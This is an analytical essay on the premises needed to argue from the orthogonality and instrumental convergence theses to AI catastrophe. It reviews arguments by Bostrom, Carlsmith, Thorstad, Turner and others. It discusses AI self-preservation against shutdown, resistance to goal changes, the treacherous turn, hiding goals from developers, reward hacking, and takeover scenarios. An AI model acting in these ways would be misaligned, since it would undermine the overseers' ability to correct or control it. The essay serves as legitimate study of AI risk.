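# The extra premises needed to argue from arbitrary AI goals and convergent subgoals to catastrophe

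## The two theses and the gap before catastrophe

Roughly, the orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, and the instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals will still tend to pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated both in a 2012 paper, and people who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have relied on them ever since. The two theses do not by themselves show that advanced AI would be a disaster for humanity, though some people cite them as if they more or less did. That conclusion requires several further premises, and much of the disagreement about AI risk is about those premises.

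### What the theses claim

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent could be very skilled in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island, calculating the decimals of pi, or making paperclips.

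Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at planning, so he can avoid taking sides in an old dispute about whether a preference can be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and argued that such a preference is irrational. Even if Parfit is right, the man might still be a superb planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a very capable planner might lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

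The thesis has some minor exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, so we can't infer from it which minds engineers will build. Bostrom makes a separate claim that an AI with one simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

The instrumental convergence thesis comes closer to a prediction. Bostrom holds that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is in most cases and in many different circumstances. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis thus makes two claims, one about what would be useful to an agent and one about what the agent is likely to do.

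Bostrom credits the idea to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess robot. A robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so a capable robot whose only goal is chess will try to stop people from switching it off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and to steal resources. Bostrom accepts the reasoning but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return every year to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

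Bostrom lists five of these convergent subgoals: self-preservation, goal preservation, self-improvement, better technology and resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips will likewise expect fewer paperclips if its engineers give it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in one sense more basic than survival, at least for software, which can copy itself and so loses little when one copy ends. But an agent might sometimes change its own goals on purpose, for instance so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

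Self-improvement leads to better decisions, and better technology gets more out of the same inputs. Both have drawbacks, and Bostrom allows that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The last subgoal on his list is acquiring resources, since matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal. He argues that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) with no serious rivals would have reason to keep acquiring them without limit for an extremely wide range of final goals. For agents with rivals of similar power, he says that further acquisition may not be worthwhile and that the strategic considerations are not yet fully understood.

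Other authors extend the list. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, mentions information and keeping one's options open, and observes that many if not all of the items are forms of power or ways to get it. That is why much of the later literature just uses the term "power-seeking".

### Bostrom's inference

The 2012 paper ends with a warning about potential dangers. Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, goes much further and concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating machine superintelligence. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential.

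Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might improve so fast that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it achieve complete world domination. The future would then depend on that AI's goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't assume the AI would care about people or anything they value. Unless its makers took special care, it might well end up with a simple, arbitrary goal such as calculating pi. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that even an AI that cared only about pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. People might be threats, and they are also made of usable matter and need much more of it to stay alive. Bostrom concludes that humanity could quickly become extinct.

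The book's central argument does not rest on the two theses alone. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps the argument with a third premise, labelled "Superpower", that the AI has the means to bring every resource on Earth, including people, under its control. Even with that premise, the map goes straight from what the AI could do, and what it would have some reason to do, to what it is likely to do.

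Bostrom admits to loose ends at this point in the book. In a footnote to *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a careful argument for the conclusion "is never explicitly formulated" and that Bostrom hedges most of his claims. Gallow drops one of these hedges when he quotes the conclusion as being about "the default outcome", where the book has the weaker "a plausible default outcome".

Others have noticed that getting from the two theses to catastrophe takes further premises. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) ask separately why AIs might seek power, why they might get it and why that might end in catastrophe. Tarsney counts two "further significant premises" between convergent power-seeking and catastrophic risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the usual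 thesis does not specify how much power AIs would pursue. Joe Carlsmith and several others have written their own numbered arguments.

### An AI that buys its zinc

Two claims don't entail a third if both could be true while the third is false, as in the following situation.

Suppose an AI that is very good at planning runs a paperclip factory, and its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc to coat the wire, and it values its own survival because it expects fewer paperclips if anyone shuts it down. The state has police, courts and an army, and is much stronger than the AI, so the AI pays its bills and buys its zinc on the open market. Two other AIs in the same state, one that cares only about chess and one that cares only about pi, also obey the law when they buy electricity and pay for backups.

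Both theses hold in this case. Some highly intelligent agents have very odd final goals, and agents with different final goals pursue survival and resources, as Bostrom predicts. Yet nobody is harmed. The case shows that the two theses alone do not imply catastrophe, though it does not refute the book's argument, because Bostrom assumes a far stronger AI.

Some made-up numbers help to show what is missing. Suppose the AI can buy 100 tonnes of zinc a year. It could instead raid the state's stockpiles and mines, which would bring in 1,000 tonnes a year if the raid worked. The raid has a 5% chance of working, and if it fails the state shuts the AI down and it gets nothing. Write *b* for the tonnes it can buy, *s* for the tonnes it could seize and *p* for the chance that seizure succeeds. If more zinc always means proportionally more paperclips, and the AI goes by the average result it can expect,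 then it will seize only when

*p* × *s* > *b*.

At present *p* × *s* is 50 and *b* is 100, so it buys. Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the same comparison in words. His pi-calculating AI turns on humanity once it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying people than by continuing to cooperate with them.

If the AI grows powerful enough that *p* is 50% and nothing else changes, seizure is worth 500 tonnes on average, and the AI attacks. Its earlier good conduct was no guide to this, because that conduct depended on its weakness. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, Bostrom (2014) calls this change the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong. Even at this strength, though, the AI would keep buying if the market could supply it with 600 tonnes a year.

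If the AI has its original strength but zinc costs four times as much, its budget buys only 25 tonnes. That is less than 50, so it tries the raid. The raid fails nineteen times out of twenty, and the state then switches the AI off. An AI that has a motive to seize things but can't hold them commits crimes but doesn't cause a catastrophe.

The law is a third thing to vary. In the original case, *p* is so low partly because guards watch the stockpiles, the police investigate thefts, and neighboring AIs would report a raid because they want the electricity to stay on. Without these safeguards, *p* might rise to 50% even though the AI is no stronger.

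The choice also depends on how much the AI wants. If the strong AI, which has an even chance of success, wants only to fill a single yearly order that uses 100 tonnes, the other 900 tonnes are worth nothing to it. Buying fills the order for certain and seizing fills it half the time, so it buys. This AI has a satiable goal, which a modest amount of resources fulfils, whereas the original had an open-ended goal, which more resources always serve better. An AI that wanted endless paperclips but also cared a good deal about the mine owners might also decide against seizing.

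Two further changes to the story are less obvious. First, the zinc in the story belongs to people, but if the AI could get all it wanted from an unclaimed asteroid and nobody tried to stop it, it would not have to take anything from anyone, however strong and greedy it was. Second, the AI might win outright and govern the country for the sake of the zinc supply, but leave its former citizens comfortable, with no say in their future. Whether that counts as an existential catastrophe is a question about value, which facts about the AI's strength or motives can't settle.

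Someone who wants to argue from the two theses to existential catastrophe therefore needs six more premises:

1. The pursuit premise: the AIs that people actually build would pursue convergent subgoals to a degree that would ruin people if the AIs succeeded.
2. The conflict premise: that pursuit would set the AIs against people, because people hold what the AIs need or stand in their way.
3. The capability premise: an AI, alone or together with others, could prevail over humanity.
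4. The incentive premise: seizing power would serve the AI better than its best cooperative option.
5. The constraint premise: law, institutions and rival AIs would neither stop the AI nor deter it.
6. The value premise: the loss of human control that followed would be an existential catastrophe.

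## How published risk arguments fill the gap

Philosophers and AI researchers have published several versions of the argument for catastrophe as numbered lists of premises. None of the main versions states all six premises above as separate steps. Some combine three or four of them into a single step, and some add steps about whether people will build dangerous AI, which the six premises take for granted.

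### The two-premise version

The shortest version comes from two critics. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce what they call the standard argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people would not be able to control it.
2. An AI of any level of intelligence can have any goal.

The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true on a charitable reading. Their complaint is that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two, so that the conclusion doesn't follow. (Every bank lends money, and the Thames has two banks, but the Thames does not have two lenders.)

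People who predict superintelligence imagine something like human intelligence, but much greater. Human intelligence includes the ability to think about one's own goals and change them. Müller and Cannon call this kind of intelligence general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is only skill at finding means to given ends.

Müller and Cannon argue that using a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout makes one of the premises doubtful. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them on ethical grounds and act on the result, and they see no reason why a far greater intellect wouldn't do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, they doubt the claim about losing control. Programs already play Go far better than any person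 and threaten nobody, because they have no information about the world beyond the board. If a Go program did learn enough about the world to see that it can't win once someone turns it off, it is unclear why it wouldn't also discover that killing people is bad, or that it ought to keep its promises.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals, is enough for both premises. An AI needs only to be extremely good at achieving its goals to turn the world into paperclips. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he doubts that general intelligence contains anything beyond instrumental intelligence.

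He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goal, but he doubts that it would often change it, for the same reason Bostrom gives for goal preservation. An AI that wants only paperclips would judge even a switch to caring about ecosystems by the number of paperclips it could expect. It would therefore switch only for the sake of paperclips, for example if a stronger AI threatened to smash it for refusing and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed.

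Häggström treats the Go player in the same way. It can consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But to an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false if the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, and it might rule out this belief too. He admits that this answer is less secure if moral realism is true, that is, if some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone wants. He leaves that question open.

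The reply rebuts the charge that the argument is invalid. A Go program is harmless because its skill is narrow, but an AI could be an excellent planner in business, war and research without doubting its goal. Even if there are moral facts, an AI might know them and not care. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any self-examination that changed them, and those people had general intelligence.

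But Häggström is describing an AI that already has one definite final goal. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see ecosystems as worthier, he answered that an AI that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. That is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether engineers will build such an AI. Häggström thinks people are confused about what their final goals are, if they have any, and a trained AI might be confused in the same way. The repaired argument also shows only that an AI beyond human control could have a dangerous goal. It doesn't show that one probably will, or that it would act on the goal at our expense.

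### The longer lists

The best-known longer version is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six steps, each of which supposes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AIs that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or military strategy.
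2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build such AIs so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the AIs in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
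6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The difficulty of building safe AIs and the prediction that some will seek power together make up the pursuit premise. The trillion dollars of damage implies two more premises, since AIs that do so much harm while gaining power have come into conflict with people and have presumably judged the attempt worthwhile. The step from that damage to the loss of all human power combines the capability premise, that the AIs are strong enough, with the constraint premise, that everyone who tries to stop them fails.

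Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, published a similar list in 2024, with 2100 as the date. Its steps are that people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed. An AI counts as "capable" only if it would succeed if it tried, so the last step is close to a truism. All the hard questions about armies, laws and rival AIs therefore fall under the first step, where a reader can easily miss them. The list also ends at disempowerment, so it has no value premise.

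The reason to expect misaligned AI to try to disempower humanity is that doing so would be useful for a large range of goals. This is instrumental convergence again, and it has to support the pursuit, conflict and incentive premises all at once. But an action can be useful for a goal without being the best way to reach it, as with the raid on the zinc mines.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, writes out the argument in order to look for holes in it. In her version there are three steps:

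1. Any superhuman AI that people build is likely to be goal-directed.
2. What such AIs want will probably be about as bad, from a human point of view, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power and resources.

The value premise in her version is unusual because it attributes the harm to what the AIs want, so a takeover by AIs with decent goals needn't be a catastrophe. Many of her own doubts are about the pursuit premise. She thinks, for instance, that an AI could reliably push toward a goal without seizing every opportunity to advance it.

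Tarsney adds two premises. The first is that if agents tend to seek power by default, the developers of a new AI can't be very sure, before they release it, that training has removed the tendency. He bases this on the orthogonality thesis and on the difficulty of giving an AI the values one wants. The second is that a superhuman AI that values power as a means would pose a catastrophic risk, and he offers three alternative reasons for it. The AI might leave people powerless, which might itself be a catastrophe. It might use its power to achieve a final goal that is terrible for people. Or it might find that the best way to get power is to kill or enslave them. Only the first of these reasons needs the value premise as stated above. Tarsney does not defend the whole argument, and he thinks it unclear whether reliably removing the tendency will be hard.

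Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, return to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude cases where AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. They therefore settle the value premise by definition and count as survival some futures that others would call disempowerment.

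The table shows where each of the six premises appears. "Stated" means that the author gives the premise as a numbered step or part of one. "Implied" means that some step could hardly be true without it. "Assumed" means that the argument depends on the premise but no step covers it.

| Argument | Pursuit | Conflict | Capability | Incentive | Constraint | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Cannon's reconstruction | Assumed | Assumed | Stated (beyond human control) | Assumed | Implied (beyond human control) | Assumed |
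| Carlsmith | Stated (steps 3 and 4) | Implied (step 4) | Implied (step 5) | Implied (step 4) | Implied (step 5) | Stated (step 6) |
| Dung | Stated (misaligned AI will try) | Given as a reason why AI will try | Stated (people can build it) | Implied (AI will try) | Follows from the meaning of "capable" | Absent; the list ends at disempowerment |
| Grace | Stated (steps 1 and 2) | Given as a reason for step 2 | Stated (step 3) | Assumed | Assumed | Stated (step 2), as a claim about the AIs' goals |
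| Cappelen and colleagues | Implied (premise 2) | Implied (premise 2) | Stated (premise 1) | Implied (premise 2) | Implied (premise 2) | Settled by definition |
| Tarsney | Stated (default tendency survives training) | Implied (danger of superhuman AI) | Implied (danger of superhuman AI) | Assumed | Assumed | One of three alternatives |

Nobody states the incentive premise as a separate step. Among critics, Svarc comes closest to spelling it out, in *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*. He points out that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always in his interest. He thinks the argument from convergent subgoals to the destruction of humanity needs a much stronger claim, which he labels "Instrumental Power Risk". The claim is that, for a wide range of plausible goals, the AI's best chance of getting what it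 wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the point and divide the question into three: how likely the AI is to seek power and self-preservation at some time, how likely people are to be treating it very badly at that time, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They say that all this only has to lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. That is a fair defense of a modest claim, but in making it they also concede that convergence alone doesn't show that an AI seeking power would cause a catastrophe.

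Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds a related gap later in the argument for catastrophe. Much of the discussion has tried to show that AIs might seize vast power, but he observes that this is not enough to show that people would lose theirs.

Carlsmith names the researcher Ben Garfinkel among several people who think the arguments for AI risk have drifted over time. A common form of this complaint is that the two original theses, as usually formulated, are true but fall far short of establishing a high level of risk, although many early presentations treated them as nearly enough. Defenders reply that the theses were a vague first picture that later writers filled in, and that every argument about AI risk still needs them.

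The two sides largely agree, since both accept the theses and want more detail about the AIs that people will really build. But "every argument" is too strong. As Bales and colleagues note, people might deliberately give an AI the goal of seeking power, and then instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain why it does so. The orthogonality thesis is harder to do without, because an argument from badly chosen goals would fail if high intelligence guaranteed good goals.

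### Multiplying the steps

A numbered argument invites people to put a probability on each step. Carlsmith gives his six steps 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, in order, and multiplies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

That was in April 2021, and in May 2022 he added a note that his estimated probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 had risen to more than 10%.

Some of the figures are better supported than others. He gives only 40% to the step from great damage to total disempowerment, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humans losing all power. He gives 95% to the last step but admits he hasn't thought about it very much. With low and high values for all the steps, the product ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.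 The first two steps cover whether anyone will be able and willing to build such AIs by 2070. A reader who no longer doubts this can drop them, and the other four multiply to just under 10%.

Some people distrust multiplying the probabilities of many steps to get an overall estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, warns of a "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses several ways it might arise. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower overall probability. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. When judging a later step, people may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and so treat the steps as more independent than they are.

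The size of that last error can be surprising. Suppose that the AI from the zinc factory can keep what it seizes only if it gets past the guards, then the police, then the army, and that an analyst gives it a 50% chance against each. Multiplying these gives 12.5%. But suppose the analyst's uncertainty is really about a single thing, which is whether the AI can read the state's encrypted messages. If it can, it has a 90% chance against each defender, and if it can't, it has a 10% chance. The analyst thinks the two possibilities equally likely, so 50% is the right figure for each defender taken alone. The chance that the AI beats all three is

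½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 0.365,

which is almost three times as high. Multiplication is not to blame for the error. The analyst should have asked how likely the AI is to beat the police given that it has already beaten the guards. The answer to that is 82%, because beating the guards is good evidence that the AI can read the messages.

Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities of this kind, so his method is correct in form, but the worry is whether anyone can supply the right numbers. As a check, he rewrites the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. He doesn't think this proves much, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-step version. He also warns that a short list can hide how many separate things have to happen. One step can also make the next one less likely, since a trillion-dollar disaster, for example, might frighten governments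 into action.

A separate problem is that the conclusion might be true even if one of the steps is false. In the zinc example, suppose that even if the AI would lose a fight, there is a 20% chance that the state puts it in charge of the stockpiles to save money. Its overall chance of getting the zinc is then 0.365 + 0.635 × 0.2, or about 49%. For this reason, Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound. For example, somebody might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his steps.

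He leaves out routes to catastrophe that involve no takeover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" path, on which AI gradually weakens economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Someone could reject the incentive premise and still worry about this path.

### Asking how humanity would survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the question round. Instead of asking what has to go wrong, they ask what would have to go right, and they describe four "survival stories":

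- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some AIs do have that goal, but people can reliably detect them and disable them.

In each story, at least one premise from the longer lists fails. If there is a technical plateau, the capability premise is false. A ban prevents people from building the AIs that the pursuit premise is about. The alignment story is much broader, because it is true if the pursuit, conflict or incentive premise fails. An AI that wants endless paperclips but does better by trading for zinc would count as aligned in this sense, although nobody has given it good values. Oversight is one way the constraint premise can fail.

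Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. To estimate how likely that is, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chance that each story fails, given that the ones before it have failed. If every story has a 50% chance of coming true, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each story 10% gets about 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets one in ten thousand. They think that strong optimism is unreasonable given the difficulties that each story faces. Even someone who is 80% sure of a plateau must put the combined chance of alignment or oversight at 75% or more to keep the total below 5%. (Their figures cover a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's.)

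The arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's, but the likely error is in the opposite direction. Someone who lists the steps to disaster may miss another way it could happen and so estimate the risk too low, while someone who lists the ways to survive may miss one and estimate it too high. Dung therefore proposes using the first method for a lower bound and the second for an upper bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

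He also suggests a survival story that the list may miss. Many superhuman AIs might exist, some or all of them misaligned and some completely outside human control, and each might be unable to take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that in principle their method gives only an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that if you have thought of all the obvious reasons why a friend might skip your party, it would be odd if he stayed away for some other reason. The comparison is not very reassuring, because we have plenty of experience with people skipping parties and none with civilizations surviving superintelligent AI.

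Correlation is a problem here too. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no idea how likely each layer of safety is to work, the relations between the layers make doom more probable than it first seems. For example, a reader who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist each have a 50% chance of being right would give every survival story, taken alone, a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the four chances of failure would give a 6.25% chance that all four stories fail, but the reader's actual figure should be about 33%, the average of the pessimist's 65.61% and the optimist's 0.01%. The method can handle this, but only if the reader becomes more pessimistic about the remaining stories each time one fails.

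Cappelen and colleagues hope that the new question will shift the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk, who would now have to explain how humanity survives. Dung thinks both sides bear the burden, which seems right, since neither disaster nor survival should be assumed by default. A skeptic also doesn't have to commit to one explanation of how humanity survives. Carlsmith gave each of his six steps at least a 40% chance, but still estimated only a 5% chance that all of them would come true. So a skeptic can reasonably say that she doesn't know which step fails, but that six uncertain steps are unlikely to all come true. The strength of this answer depends on how independent the steps are.

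## From goals an AI could have to goals it would pursue at ruinous cost

The pursuit premise is a prediction about the AIs that people actually build, so it needs support beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which goals are possible.

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires might as well be drawn at random from all possible desires. But he thinks it fair to object that an AI trained for some job is more likely to want to do that job than to want any other given thing. A defender of the pursuit premise therefore has to explain how training would go wrong, and why so badly.

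### How training could go wrong

The usual explanation is that engineers can't write down everything they care about, so they reward a system for something they can measure, which may differ from what they wanted. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. He also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives tumors to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

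Even when the reward is right, a system may learn the wrong goal from it, an error researchers call goal misgeneralization. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such errors, since they can't easily determine a large system's goals from its inner workings. A system that wanted to disempower people would also have a good reason not to tell its developers.

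The evidence for these failures is uneven. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting badly specified rewards, growing evidence of goal misgeneralization, and no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper suggests that the absence of clear power-seeking cases is probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. The review came before AI companies disclosed a series of break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026.

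Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in all these ways to some degree. But an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned without worrying anyone, and the pursuit premise requires much worse misalignment than that.

### From useful to ruinous

To show how much worse, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

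- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

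Goal Realization can be true of an agent when Goal Pursuit is false. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, being a billionaire might help Gallow, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time it would take.

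The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even larger. Most people want to be paid every month, but few rob banks, and very few try to take over the world. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which itself builds on instrumental convergence, concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction."

Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough to lead an AI to disempower people. In catastrophic underweighting, the AI treats some kinds of human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In rapid swamping, the AI values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

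Suppose the AI from the paperclip factory gains 1 point for each tonne of paperclips and ought to count the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 1,000,000 points. If it underweights disempowerment, counting it as a loss of only 50 points, it will disempower everyone to make 51 extra tonnes. If it counts the full million but could make two million extra tonnes by taking over the world's steelworks, the gain swamps the loss and it will still disempower everyone. Reducing the value it places on paperclips would prevent the swamping but might not fix the underweighting, because an AI that gives little weight to disempowering people can be dangerous even when it has fairly little to gain.

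Much of the dispute is about how an AI would come to give human power proper weight. Developers might easily leave that concern out or get it wrong if they have to add it deliberately, but severe misalignment looks less likely if an AI picks it up from broad training on human writing.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to settle part of the question with mathematics. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which models an agent that moves among a finite number of states and gets a fixed reward for each state it visits. The rewards represent the agent's goals, and an optimal agent takes the route with the highest total reward.

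They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and put this into a formula. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the best total the agent could collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over many ways of assigning rewards to states, so the measure covers many goals. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

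For example, suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, where its reward averages 1/2, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has more power, because it gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the counting behind the theorem with a simplified version of Pac-Man, the video game in which ghosts chase the player. The game has three possible endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the highest value in two of them, and one of the survival endings gets it in the other four.

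Suppose one choice leads to a set of options that contains a relabeled copy of the options available after another choice. Then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, at least as many reorderings of the rewards favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so the reorderings tend to favor the alternatives. Turner and colleagues infer that optimal agents of this sort would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They only conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

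Thorstad thinks the argument shifts the premise. Shutdown avoidance would help explain why an AI already determined to disempower humanity is hard to stop, but not why it would be determined to do so. Seeking power in the technical sense doesn't explain this either, because it only means getting into a good position to achieve one's goals. An AI that wanted to save the whales would do the same. Gallow has a related complaint about definitions that make power useful automatically. Birthday candles that cost nothing are useful in the same sense, but nobody predicts that superintelligent AIs will use them.

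Thorstad also changes the environment by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reorderings of the rewards favor entering it. Perhaps AIs would really do this, in which case we could make them safe by teaching them about Dreamland. Or perhaps a sophisticated AI would see that these states are all much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. Thorstad has more sympathy with the second answer, but it also undermines the original argument, because it implies that the number of states an option leads to is little evidence of whether an agent will choose it.

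Thorstad's last objection is that reordered values are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it actually has. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he puts on those two outcomes, he would rob her. With blackmail and murder added as options, most reorderings of his values favor some crime, but this hardly makes him more likely to commit one. His values didn't come from a random reordering, and neither would those of an AI with decent training data and some capacity to learn about morality.

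The best defense of the theorem concerns the process that produces agents. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result doesn't require an optimal agent, only a "retargetable" decision procedure. Suppose that for every setting of the process that leads to death there are *n* others that lead to survival, with no overlap between these groups. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A procedure that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The settings also don't have to include every reordering. One could count only the rewards that a developer might plausibly choose, provided they include the alternatives that lead to survival.

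This suggests an answer to Dreamland. People will ask AIs to write software, run factories and look for cures, and an AI can't do any of these jobs while it is off. Few customers will pay for one particular way of counting sheep, so making Dreamland bigger adds no settings that matter. This answer also helps a little with the old lady, because the variation now comes from the many jobs people want done.

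But the theorem still counts settings and doesn't measure how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to choose good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage bad power-seeking. For realistic jobs, the theorem implies only that an AI can usually do more of its job if it stays on. We would need experiments to learn how hard it would resist shutdown, and the theorem doesn't establish any limit on what it would do to people in the process. So the theorem supports Goal Pursuit for survival, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

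Turner has since criticized some of this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he disputes prominent counting arguments about AI. He also writes that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of the mistaken idea that training by reward produces agents that maximize reward.

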